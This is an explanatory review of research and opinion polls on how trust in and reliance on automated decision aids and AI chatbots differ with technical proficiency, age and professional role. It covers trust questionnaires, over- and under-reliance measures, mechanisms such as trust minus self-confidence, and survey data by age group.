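# How trust in automated decision aids varies with technical proficiency, age and professional role

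## What trust, reliance and proficiency mean, and how they are measured

An automated decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Examples include a navigation app that proposes a route, software that marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray, and a chatbot that answers a question about a symptom. Psychologists and engineers studied such systems in aircraft, factories and ships long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

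A common explanation for why some people trust decision aids less than others is technical proficiency, meaning skill and experience with digital technology. People with little of it, especially older people, are thought to trust the aids least. Some evidence fits this explanation. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a survey of social-media users in Poland, trust in AI rose with digital competency and frequency of AI use. Some people also explain themselves this way. In *Operationalizing Digital Health Equity in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aids*, a study of AI tools that help older patients make treatment decisions, one patient said, "I'm just not good with technology."

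Vordenberg (2024), in *Investigating Older Adults' Perceptions of AI Tools for Medication Decisions*, asked 1,245 Americans aged 65 and over how likely they would be to stop taking a medicine on an AI app's recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 6. In a scenario like the one they were given, a 70-year-old woman who has never had a heart attack has taken low-dose aspirin every day for years to prevent one. She has just learned that aspirin raises the risk of bleeding, and an AI app that reads her health record recommends that she stop. People more confident with apps were more inclined to follow the AI, which fits the common explanation that low proficiency leads to low trust, but people with higher health literacy were less inclined to follow it. Either group could reasonably be called proficient. The survey also measured what respondents predicted they would do, not what they did. Assessing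 the common explanation therefore requires clear definitions of both proficiency and trust.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual definition of trust, which is a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does with the advice.

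Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, which is trust. The attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour, which is reliance, if circumstances allow. Any step can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on or decide that doing so isn't worth the trouble. Someone may also think poorly of a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on human decisions with AI advice. *Guided By AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which people who knew the task well reported more trust in an AI teammate but followed its suggestions less. Receptivity, the willingness to use AI or to have it do a task, belongs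 to the intention stage, and it too can be high where trust is low.

Over-reliance means following an aid's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the machines could have brought. Calibrated reliance, which Raees and Papangelis call appropriate reliance, means following an aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

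Two tendencies may lie behind the errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that does at least as well. *Guided By AI* defines aversion more loosely, as discounting suggestions from AI more heavily than suggestions from people, so its definition would include a doctor who sensibly ignores a bad program. An error does not always reflect one of these tendencies. A radiologist who follows a wrong recommendation has over-relied on it, but this is not automation bias if they checked the image carefully and made an honest mistake.

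### Measuring trust with questionnaires

Because trust is an attitude, researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. The most common is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". To get a single score, the researcher reverses the distrust items, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and averages all twelve.

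There is decent evidence that the scale measures what it should. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, had people read about a virtual assistant that helps customers choose a phone plan. Some read that the last plan it recommended had poor reception and too little data, and others read that the plan had worked out well. Average trust was 3.4 in the first group and 5.0 in the second. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant. This second result is weaker than it looks, because each person reported both their trust and their intention after reading the same short story, and none of them had an assistant to follow.

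Researchers disagree about whether one score is enough. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 participants interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and found that the scale worked acceptably only when they treated trust and distrust as separate dimensions. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, yet they average all twelve items. That average can give very different users similar scores. A user who is both confident and wary and gives 6 to every statement scores 4.3, close to the 4.0 of a user who has no view and gives 4 to every statement.

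The twelfth item, "I am familiar with the system", causes a separate problem when comparing trust across levels of proficiency. Suppose experienced and inexperienced users answer the other eleven items identically, but the experienced users mark 7 for familiarity and the inexperienced users mark 1. The experienced group's average trust score is then half a point higher, purely because of its experience. Jirak and colleagues (2026) left the item out of their survey of seafarers in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, which is the right choice for a study that compares levels of experience. Another questionnaire, described in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, has 19 items and puts familiarity in a separate subscale, although researchers can still combine all the items into one total.

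Other instruments are narrower or broader. Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, used a single question about the extent to which respondents would trust the self-driving car in a given scenario. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, used eleven items about health advice from chatbots. Some items concern beliefs, such as whether the chatbots are honest, and others concern actions, such as whether the respondent would share their address or act on the advice without hesitation. In Lee and See's sequence, the items about actions measure intentions, and a respondent who guards her privacy could score low on them even if she thinks the advice is excellent.

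The timing of the question also matters. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 adults do a picture-recognition task with an automated aid and rate their trust on a slider from 0 to 100 after each of 40 rounds. A right recommendation raised trust by one or two points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by about four or five. Participants whose aid was right 80% of the time finished at 74 on the slider but scored 54 on the Jian items afterwards. An opinion poll about AI in general and a rating after 40 rounds with one aid may both be called measures of "trust", but there is no reason to expect the numbers to match.

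### Counting followed and rejected advice

Researchers can measure reliance without a questionnaire, from the decisions people make. They give people a series of cases with known answers and show them an aid's recommendation for each. The simplest measure is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, called the agreement fraction.

An invented example shows why that count is not enough. An aid answers 100 yes/no cases and gets 80 right. Two users, Anna and Ben, each follow it 80 times and overrule it 20. Because each case has only two possible answers, overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the correct one.

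| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 72 | 64 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Correct final answers | 72 + 12 = 84 | 64 + 4 = 68 |
| Over-reliance | 8/20 = 40% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Under-reliance | 8/80 = 10% | 16/80 = 20% |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that a person rejects. Ben does worse than Anna on both, although they follow the aid equally often. He accepts 80% of recommendations whether they are right or wrong, so he could expect the same result from overruling one in five at random. He would do better by accepting them all, which would give him 80 correct answers. Anna can partly tell good advice from bad, and she gets more answers right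 than the aid would alone.

Other users who follow the aid 80 times could score lower or higher than both Anna and Ben, anywhere from 60 correct answers (by rejecting 20 right recommendations and no wrong ones) to 100. Anna and Ben might also give identical answers on the Jian scale. A study that reported only average trust, or only average reliance, would then show no difference between them.

The relation between the two error rates and the final score fits in one line. If the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, and *o* and *u* stand for over-reliance and under-reliance, then

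share of correct answers = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

For Anna this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, each percentage point of under-reliance loses four times as many correct answers as a point of over-reliance, because right advice is four times as common. So a user who accepts all advice, with over-reliance of 100%, still gets more answers right than Ben. A study that reports over-reliance but not under-reliance is therefore incomplete. The formula weighs all errors equally, although some may be more serious than others. For example, missing a tumour is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

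The full table doesn't show how many of Anna's answers the advice changed. She followed 72 right recommendations, but if she would have given 60 of those answers without any aid, the advice changed at most 12 of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) criticizes simple agreement for this reason, since it doesn't distinguish people who defer to the aid from people who happened to think the same. Researchers can separate the two by collecting an answer before the advice as well as after it. Yang and colleagues had participants pick a picture, see the recommendation, and then pick again. With both answers, researchers can compute the switch fraction, the share of cases in which a person changes their first answer to adopt the advice. For numerical estimates they use the weight of advice, which measures how far the person moves toward the advice. Someone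 who first guesses 100, sees the aid's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5.

Both measures describe how much the advice moves people, whether the advice is good or bad. To judge calibration, researchers have to look at cases where the person and the aid disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the aid's answer, out of those where the person starts out wrong and the aid is right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person starts out right and the aid is wrong. Both should be high. Raees and Papangelis found these measures in about 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed, while most of the others counted over-reliance and under-reliance from final answers alone.

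### What "proficiency" can refer to

Studies of the claim use at least five different things as proficiency, and a person can have plenty of one and little of another.

Frequency of use is the easiest measure to ask about, but it is also the hardest to interpret because people who trust AI will tend to use it more. When frequent users are more trusting, their trust may have come before their use.

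Most surveys of older people record self-rated skill. Vordenberg's respondents rated their confidence with apps and with electronic health records. Rovira and colleagues used the Computer Proficiency Questionnaire, in which people rate their comfort with tasks like printing and email, for a total of up to 30 points. Their older participants averaged 26 and their younger ones 29, so the scale could do little to distinguish skilled people from very skilled ones. Jirak and colleagues instead used a scale of technology anxiety, whose items include "I am not a technology person". All of these measures capture how people feel about their skill, as does Vordenberg's measure of health literacy, which was based on confidence in filling out medical forms.

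AI literacy means knowing how AI works and where it fails, and people often misjudge how much of it they have. Zhou and colleagues recorded familiarity with chatbots, frequency of use and tested knowledge separately. Their two test questions asked which statement best describes a large language model and how one should approach the information it provides. The score, from 0 to 2, is coarse, but it was enough to show a pattern contrary to the common claim. Among participants who saw only a standard disclaimer, those with less understanding of the technology trusted it more.

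Studies usually record formal training, such as a course or a professional licence, as a simple category. Jirak and colleagues, for example, recorded education and rank, from nautical student to captain. A licence shows that someone once met a standard, but they may never have worked with the aid in question.

Domain expertise is skill in the task on which the aid gives advice, such as reading X-rays or avoiding collisions at sea. It is distinct from computer skill and from self-confidence, which is a person's belief that they can do the task well without the aid. Even novices may be very self-confident. Researchers do not always measure these separately. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) builds its index of expertise from 28 items, four for each of seven skills. The four items cover years of experience, how often the person uses the skill without AI, confidence in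 their own ability, and how often they use AI for it. The index correlates at 0.48 with willingness to trust and delegate to AI, but a quarter of its items measure AI use, so some of that correlation may come from how the index was built.

Experiments on reliance provide little evidence about domain expertise so far, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers. This gap matters particularly for claims about age, because people gain job experience as they get older. An older captain may be the person on the bridge least comfortable with new software and also the best judge of its advice.

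## Why skill and age might raise or lower trust

Such a captain might overrule a collision-avoidance aid because new software makes them uneasy, or because they trust the aid but trust their own judgment more. An observer would see the same decision in either case. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms by which skill and age could affect trust and reliance, and some of them predict opposite effects.

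### Where age and skill enter models of trust

Lee and See describe trust as part of a loop. People who trust an aid use it, see how well it performs, and adjust their trust. The loop can turn a small initial difference in trust into a large one. Suppose two operators have almost the same opinion of a new automatic controller, but only one trusts it enough to switch it on. If the controller works well, that operator sees this and trusts it more, while the other has no new reason to change their mind. The effect should be weaker for aids that display their advice to everyone, because even a sceptic can then see how often the advice is right.

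A person's general inclination to trust matters most at the start, when they know little about the system, and less as they gain experience with it.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies and divided trust into dispositional, situational and learned parts. Dispositional trust is the tendency a person brings to any automated system. Situational trust depends on the task and the circumstances, such as workload and risk. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system and how it has behaved.

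Age belongs to dispositional trust in this scheme, along with culture, gender and personality. Skill falls under the other two parts. Domain expertise and self-confidence affect situational trust, because the same person can be an expert at one task and a novice at another, while experience with the aid or similar aids affects learned trust. An age gap in a survey could therefore come from any of the three parts, since older and younger respondents also do different jobs and have used different systems. Hoff and Bashir had little evidence on age, as only 8 of the 127 studies they reviewed examined ageing, according to *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* by Pak, Rovira and colleagues.

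### Unfamiliar systems can seem difficult or impressive

The idea that low proficiency lowers trust fits well with technology acceptance models, which explain why people adopt or avoid a technology. The best known, the Technology Acceptance Model and the later Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, both emphasize how easy people expect a system to be and how much they expect it to help them. Rehman (2026), in *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, applies these models to decision aids. Ease of use raises both expectations, the expectations raise trust, and trust raises the intention to rely on the aid. People with little skill expect the aid to be hard to use, so they should trust it less and use it less. Anxiety could have the same effect, because people who are afraid of pressing the wrong button expect more effort and more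 mistakes.

Rehman found these links in questionnaire answers from 345 adults. But all of them had a university education and at least moderate experience with decision aids, and only a tenth were over 45. The results suggest that experienced users who find an aid easy to use also tend to trust it, but the sample provides little evidence about people who find such aids confusing.

Familiarity did not predict trust well in Pak and colleagues' own experiment. They had 146 people read 16 short stories about everyday automation and rate, from 1 to 7, whether the character should trust it. The participants were cadets at the US Military Academy, civilian students, and older adults with an average age of about 70. An earlier survey found that both young and old people know consumer electronics best, followed by banking technology, with transport and health technology further behind. Yet the older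 adults rated transport technology 6.3 and banking technology only 4.0, while students rated them 5.0 and 4.1. The stories differed in other ways, such as how serious a failure would be, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of familiarity.

Pak and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted devices like automatic brakes because they did not know the devices' limits. On this rival account, not understanding a system makes it more impressive and people more willing to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, partly because it seems magical to them. Lee and See cite a related experiment in which operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose began with strong faith in it. Such faith may not last, because people who expect automation to be perfect sometimes stop using it once they find that it isn't.

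Trust could also rise and then fall as knowledge increases. Someone who has barely heard of AI might avoid it, someone who knows a little might be dazzled by it, and someone who knows a lot might be more measured. A straight-line fit would miss this pattern, and Horowitz and Kahn did find a curved relation in a survey experiment.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that people choose between automation and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in their own ability. When both are rated on the same scale, a person tends to rely on the automation if their trust is higher than their self-confidence.

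| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid (*T*) | 4 | 5 |
| Self-confidence (*S*) | 3 | 6 |
| *T* − *S* | +1 | −1 |
| Decision | Follows the aid | Uses own judgement |

The expert trusts the aid more than the novice does but relies on it less. A training course could produce the same pattern in one person. If it raised the novice's trust from 4 to 5 and their self-confidence from 3 to 6, they would trust the aid more but stop following it, because their self-confidence would now exceed their trust.

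The idea came from experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, where operators could run parts of the process by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) modelled how the operators' choices changed over time. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias together explained 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the controllers.

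Later tests support the idea less consistently. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, had about 150 students dispatch trucks from a simulated warehouse while matching package codes. They chose twice whether to switch on an alert that told them when a truck was full. Those who never switched it on had far more confidence in themselves than trust in the alert, and the gap was smallest among those who switched it on both times. In another of Patton's experiments, 50 people looked for a hostile ship among others on a screen and could use an automated aid. Trust minus self-confidence (*T* − *S*) was only weakly linked to use of the aid (a correlation of 0.27, *p* = 0.06), and some participants with high trust and low self-confidence never used it.

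The warehouse results also show that using an aid doesn't depend strictly on trusting it more than oneself. On average, students rated their self-confidence about a point higher than their trust, yet more than half switched on the alert. A 5 for trust need not mean the same as a 5 for self-confidence, so the difference between the two ratings is more useful for comparing people than for predicting one person's choice.

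Trust alone is a poor guide to who relies on automation most. Patton averaged the correlations between trust and reliance in earlier studies and got 0.13, so differences in trust account for less than 2% of the variation in reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, likewise conclude that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more. Lee's much higher figures are compatible with this because Lee followed the same operators from trial to trial and allowed for their individual biases, whereas the correlation of 0.13 mostly reflects differences between people. The low figure is more relevant to claims about age and skill, which also compare different people.

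Experts are not always more self-confident than novices. Lee and See describe a study in which students had more self-confidence than pilots and were less inclined to hand tasks to automation. The pilots' greater familiarity with automation may explain the difference. In Patton's ship task, people who did badly without the aid were no more likely to use it than people who did well, even though the aid raised average accuracy from 26% to 43%. Lee and See also cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed equally well. Expertise should therefore reduce reliance only when it makes people feel more capable. Whether lower reliance is good depends on whether the person or the aid is right more often.

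### Knowledge and calibration

Knowledge might also change how closely trust follows the aid's reliability without changing average trust. Lee and See call this closeness "resolution". The higher the resolution of a person's trust, the more they trust a good aid over a poor one.

Pak and colleagues found such a difference between students and cadets. The automation worked in half of the study's stories and failed in the other half.

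| | Automation that worked | Automation that failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.55 |
| Cadets | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.65 |

A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the two groups trust automation equally. Pak and colleagues did not measure how much the participants knew about automation, so the figures illustrate the pattern but don't show that knowledge causes it.

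There are good reasons to think that knowledge could have this effect. According to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), an accurate mental model allows an operator to understand and predict a system's behaviour. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes information about a system's capabilities and limits as crucial for calibrating trust. Lee and See report that people will rely even on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, presumably because they can work around it.

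If this mechanism is right, knowledgeable people should trust an excellent aid more than others do and a poor aid less. Two surveys of different aids could therefore both be correct in finding opposite relations between knowledge and trust. However, knowledge may not be enough to catch an aid's failures when people are busy. Operators who had other tasks besides monitoring reliable automation often missed its failures, and so did highly experienced pilots.

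### Memory, exposure and general trustfulness

Most explanations of age differences in laboratory studies concern working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. This ability tends to decline with age. To catch an aid's mistake, a user has to remember the recommendation, work out an answer independently and compare the two. Rovira and colleagues add that users must also keep track of the aid's earlier errors to update their picture of it, and think of an alternative once they notice a problem. All of these steps use working memory, so older users should miss more errors, lower their trust less after a failure and follow more wrong advice. This contradicts the common belief that older people trust decision aids too little.

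Some evidence suggests that younger adults lower their trust more than older adults do when automation fails. Rovira and colleagues gave 138 people short scenarios about self-driving cars. Average trust did not differ reliably between the age groups, but younger adults lowered their trust more when the car failed. Pak and colleagues found a larger difference. Older adults rated their trust at 5.0 when the automation worked and 4.9 when it failed, while students' ratings fell by about two points.

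Yet poor memory does not explain these results very well. The scenarios told readers directly what went wrong, so readers had little to remember and did not have to detect the error while doing something else. In one of Pak and colleagues' stories, a weather radio warned a rancher about a storm more than 500 miles away. Like the older adults, the cadets did not lower their trust, even though they were about 19 on average and had no age-related memory decline. Pak and colleagues suggest that military training may encourage cadets to treat automation as a teammate.

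Another possible explanation is lifetime exposure to technology. People who grew up without computers may be less comfortable with automation, and this unfamiliarity would lower their trust. Patton mentions the common observation that older generations prefer a printed newspaper to a news app. However, older people's past exposure to computers changes quickly from one generation to the next. A person who is 70 in 2026 was about 25 when IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, while a person who was 70 when Lee and See published their review in 2004 was about 47 at the launch. Findings about exposure can therefore go out of date even if findings about memory do not.

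In the warehouse experiment, students who first did the task by hand were later more likely to switch on the alert than students who began with it. Patton suggests that working by hand may have made the alert's benefits more obvious. The students spent only a few minutes in a laboratory, which is very different from living for decades without computers, but the result suggests that early exposure to automation does not always increase its use.

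Older people might also be more trusting in general. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Age-Related Differences in Trust* (Bailey and Leon, 2019) combined 38 data sets and found that older adults were more trusting than young adults by an average of 0.22 standard deviations (*g* = 0.22). If both groups' scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen older adult would be more trusting than a randomly chosen young adult about 56% of the time.

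The difference in trust between older and younger adults depended on the signs of trustworthiness they saw. It was 0.33 when the signs were negative, 0.31 when they were neutral, and 0.15 when they were positive, though the last was not statistically significant. When the signs were negative, older adults reported more trust and also behaved more trustingly. When the signs were neutral, they only reported more trust. If the same were true of decision aids, older people would differ from younger people mainly in trusting poor aids too much.

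However, Bailey and Leon's analysis was not specific to machines, and Lee and See find no reliable relation between how much someone trusts people in general and how much they trust a particular person. People who trust readily are also not necessarily careless. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 19%.

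### Separating ageing from cohort effects

Memory decline is an effect of ageing, while growing up without computers is a cohort effect, which comes from when people were born. One survey cannot separate the two because of simple arithmetic:

age = survey year − birth year.

In a 2026 survey, the 76-year-olds were born around 1950 and the 26-year-olds around 2000, so a difference in trust between them could come from their age or from when they were born.

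Suppose that trust changes by *a* points for each year a person ages and by *b* points for each later year of birth. In a single survey, people who are one year older were also born one year earlier, so their trust differs by *a* − *b*. If trust is 0.02 points lower for each additional year of age, ageing could lower it by 0.02 points a year while year of birth has no effect. Ageing could also have no effect while each later year of birth raises trust by 0.02 points. Ageing could even raise trust by 0.01 points a year if each later year of birth raises it by 0.03. The survey results would be the same in all three cases, and a larger sample would not distinguish them.

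If older people trust decision aids less because of ageing, today's 50-year-olds will become less trusting as they grow old. If the cause is when people were born, today's 50-year-olds will keep their present attitudes, and the gap between age groups may shrink as new generations replace older ones.

Following the same people for 20 years would show whether their trust changes, but not whether ageing caused the change, because AI and its reputation would change too. Researchers can repeat the survey with people of many ages, but age still equals survey year minus birth year. Separating the effects of the three therefore requires an extra assumption, for example that changes in public opinion did not steadily raise or lower trust.

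Experiments can test particular mechanisms more directly. Researchers could give young adults a second task that occupies their working memory and see whether they begin to miss an aid's errors, as older adults are thought to. They could also compare older and younger people with equal technical experience, although older people with that much experience may be unusual for their generation.

The mechanisms make the following predictions. Several could operate at once, and some would cancel each other out in an average.

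| Mechanism | Prediction for trust | Prediction for reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity and anxiety | Less skilled users trust aids less | Less skilled users follow less advice, including good advice |
| Awe at a system one does not understand | Less knowledgeable users are more impressed and may trust more until they see an error | Less knowledgeable users are more willing to use the aid at first but may abandon it after an error |
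| Trust minus self-confidence | No general prediction | Users who are confident in their own ability rely less, even if they trust the aid more |
| Knowledge and calibration | Average trust stays the same, but knowledgeable users trust good aids more and poor aids less | Knowledgeable users show less over-reliance and less under-reliance |
| Declining working memory | Older users lower their trust less after errors | Older users follow more wrong advice |
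| Lifetime exposure to technology | Generations that grew up with less technology trust aids less | Those generations rely less, and the age gap shrinks as newer generations replace them |
| General trustfulness | Older users trust more, especially when an aid shows signs of being poor | Older users follow more advice from poor aids |

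## Opinion polls and interviews on age

Opinion polls show how attitudes to AI differ by age across whole populations, but not which of these mechanisms explains the differences. The direction of the difference depends on the question. In the United States, for example, young adults use AI more than any other age group and are also the most likely to expect it to harm society.

### Young Americans use AI most and expect the most harm

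Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Pew asked whether they ever use a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and how confident they are in their ability to use one. It also asked whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years will be positive, negative or equally both, with "not sure" as a fourth option.

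| Share of all adults (%) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Very or extremely confident in using them | 31 | 23 | 12 | 6 |
| Expect a negative impact on society | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Expect a positive impact on society | 14 | 17 | 18 | 15 |
| Not sure about the impact on society | 8 | 12 | 12 | 21 |

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the survey, gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the youngest group and 3 for the oldest. The 13-point gap in expected harm is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

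These answers are compatible because they concern different things. A student may trust a chatbot's explanation of a rash and still expect AI to take the job she is training for. If she thinks AI is very capable, she has reason to use it and to worry about it. Trust in Lee and See's sense concerns a person's own goals, so a forecast about society is a poor measure of it.

Older people also look less pessimistic partly because more of them have no opinion. Excluding people without an opinion narrows the gap from 13 points to 8, with 52% of the youngest group (48 out of 92) and 44% of the oldest (35 out of 79) expecting a negative impact. Many older people have little to base an opinion on, as three in ten of those aged 65 and over had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with one in twenty adults under 30.

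Pew got a similar result when it asked how AI would affect respondents personally. Of adults under 30, 37% expected a negative effect, compared with 28% of those aged 65 and over, and 29% of the older group were unsure. The question again covered the next 20 years, which may seem less relevant to an 80-year-old. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly hardly varied by age, ranging from 61% to 65%.

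Chatbot use is rising fast. In August 2024, 12% of people aged 65 and over told Pew they had used a chatbot. Eighteen months later 23% said they used one, even though Pew had changed its question from "have you ever used" to the slightly stricter "do you ever use". The rise is too fast to be explained by ageing or by one generation replacing another. Use among the youngest group rose by just as much, so the gap between the youngest and oldest groups stayed at 43 points.

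### Counting users and non-users

Most of Pew's percentages are shares of all adults, including those who never use chatbots. Only 11% of people aged 65 and over get medical advice from chatbots, compared with 27% of adults under 30, but only 23% of the older group use chatbots at all. Nearly half of older users (11/23) therefore get medical advice from them, which is at least as high as the share of younger users, so the gap between the age groups is not good evidence that older people distrust AI's medical advice.

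| Share of chatbot users (%), calculated from Pew's figures | 18–29 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 82 | 87 |
| Get medical advice | 41 | 48 |
| Get news | 23 | 35 |
| Get emotional support or advice | 30 | 9 |
| Very or extremely confident in using chatbots | 47 | 26 |

The sample has only about 300 users aged 65 and over, so differences of less than about eight points could be due to chance. Even so, it shows no sign that older users avoid asking about their health, though they do avoid asking for emotional support and feel less sure of their skill.

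The figures for all adults exaggerate older people's reluctance to take medical advice from a chatbot, but the figures for users alone probably understate it. Two thirds of young adults use chatbots, probably including many who have doubts about them. The quarter of older people who use them may be the most enthusiastic of their generation, because those with doubts have stayed away.

Gottfried and colleagues asked the 2,502 non-users how much each of five reasons explained why they did not use chatbots. Sixty per cent gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information and 45% doubt that chatbots give accurate information. Not knowing how to use them was a major reason for 29%. Some people may find it easier to say they aren't interested than to admit they don't know how, and the answers come from non-users of all ages. Still, the answers suggest that lack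 of skill is an obstacle, but not the most common one.

It isn't always clear who counts as a non-user. In Pew's survey, 38% of people aged 65 and over said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, compared with 23% who use chatbots. A further 14% were not sure whether they read the summaries. Among people who search for health information online, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of those aged 65 and over reported seeing AI-generated answers in their results, compared with 69% of those aged 18 to 34. Some of the others may have seen such an answer without recognizing it.

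A broad definition of AI can also make AI use look much more common among older people. The University of Michigan's *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* (2025) found that 55% of people aged 50 and over had used AI, a higher share than Pew later found in any group over 50. But the Michigan poll covered all AI technologies "that you speak or type to", including voice assistants.

### Trust in advice about money and health

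Younger people are more trusting than older people when pollsters ask about advice rather than society. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports a Gallup survey that asked how much confidence people had in the expertise of various sources about managing money. Among Americans, 36% of millennials and 32% of Gen Z adults had at least some confidence in AI, compared with 27% of Generation X and 15% of baby boomers, who were roughly 62 to 80 years old. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed 5,075 adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, and that only 3% had a great deal of confidence in AI.

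The generations also differ in their access to other sources of financial guidance. Of the boomers who had looked for guidance in the past year, 55% had used a professional adviser and 7% had used AI. In Gen Z, the figures were 14% and about a quarter. Morga points out that many younger people cannot easily afford an adviser. Boomers may therefore be comparing AI with a professional they have known for years, and Gen Z may be comparing it with a web search.

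Another survey, for TD Bank, found much higher use. According to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*, 77% of Gen Z and 30% of boomers said they used AI to make financial decisions. Younger people used AI more in both surveys, but the figure for boomers was four times as high as in Gallup's. This may be partly because "financial decisions" can include everyday purchases, and the two surveys also had different samples. Wording mattered a great deal even within the TD survey. Sixty-two per cent of Americans trusted AI to provide honest and reliable information, but only 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations autonomously, a 44-point difference that is twice the gap between millennials and boomers in Gallup's survey.

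The age gap appears smaller for health information. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) describes a survey of 1,096 US adults by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About four in ten people aged 60 and over had not used AI for health information and did not plan to, compared with more than three in ten of those aged 18 to 45. This difference is close to the sampling error because each age group had so few respondents. Across all ages, 6% trusted AI more than their own health care provider and 15% trusted it just as much. NORC's follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, reports that use increased most among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users.

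Polls of older people alone cannot show whether trust differs by age. In the Michigan poll, 46% of people aged 50 and over had very little or no trust in AI-generated information, but there was no younger group to compare them with. Gallup found that many younger adults are sceptical too, with about two thirds of millennials and Gen Z adults lacking even some confidence in AI's financial expertise.

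In an earlier poll by the health policy organisation KFF, seven in ten people aged 65 and over were not confident that they could tell whether information from a chatbot was true. The age gap was smaller among AI users alone, with 54% of those under 50 confident, compared with 41% of those aged 50 and over. The poll did not test whether the confident users were better at telling true answers from false ones.

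### Trusting AI over one's own judgement

The widest age gap in a poll about advice comes from Australia, where Amplitude (2026), a company that sells AI analytics software, found that 31% of workers aged 18 to 24 trusted AI recommendations over their own judgement, compared with 4% of those aged 55 to 64. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI yet to boom with Boomers but young workers trust it*, gives the sample as more than 1,000 office workers. Even if each age group had only 50 people, a 27-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

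What the gap means is less certain, because the question measures both trust in AI and self-confidence. An experienced accountant and a trainee may have equally high opinions of an AI tool, yet only the trainee would say he trusts it over his own judgement, because he is less sure of himself. His trust may also be justified, if the tool is more accurate about tax than he is.

Amplitude also asked workers to rate their trust in AI outputs from 1 to 5, which comes closer to measuring trust alone. The average was 2.59, but the company did not publish a breakdown by age. The low figure fits with *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a 47-country survey that found low trust in AI among Australians. Amplitude found a much smaller age gap in use than in trusting AI over oneself. Among the youngest workers, 39% used AI daily, compared with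 20% of those aged 55 to 64.

Amplitude concludes that distrust among senior leaders is holding Australian businesses back. However, its figures compare age groups, and many office workers in their late fifties do not hold leadership roles. The company also has a commercial interest in persuading businesses to adopt AI.

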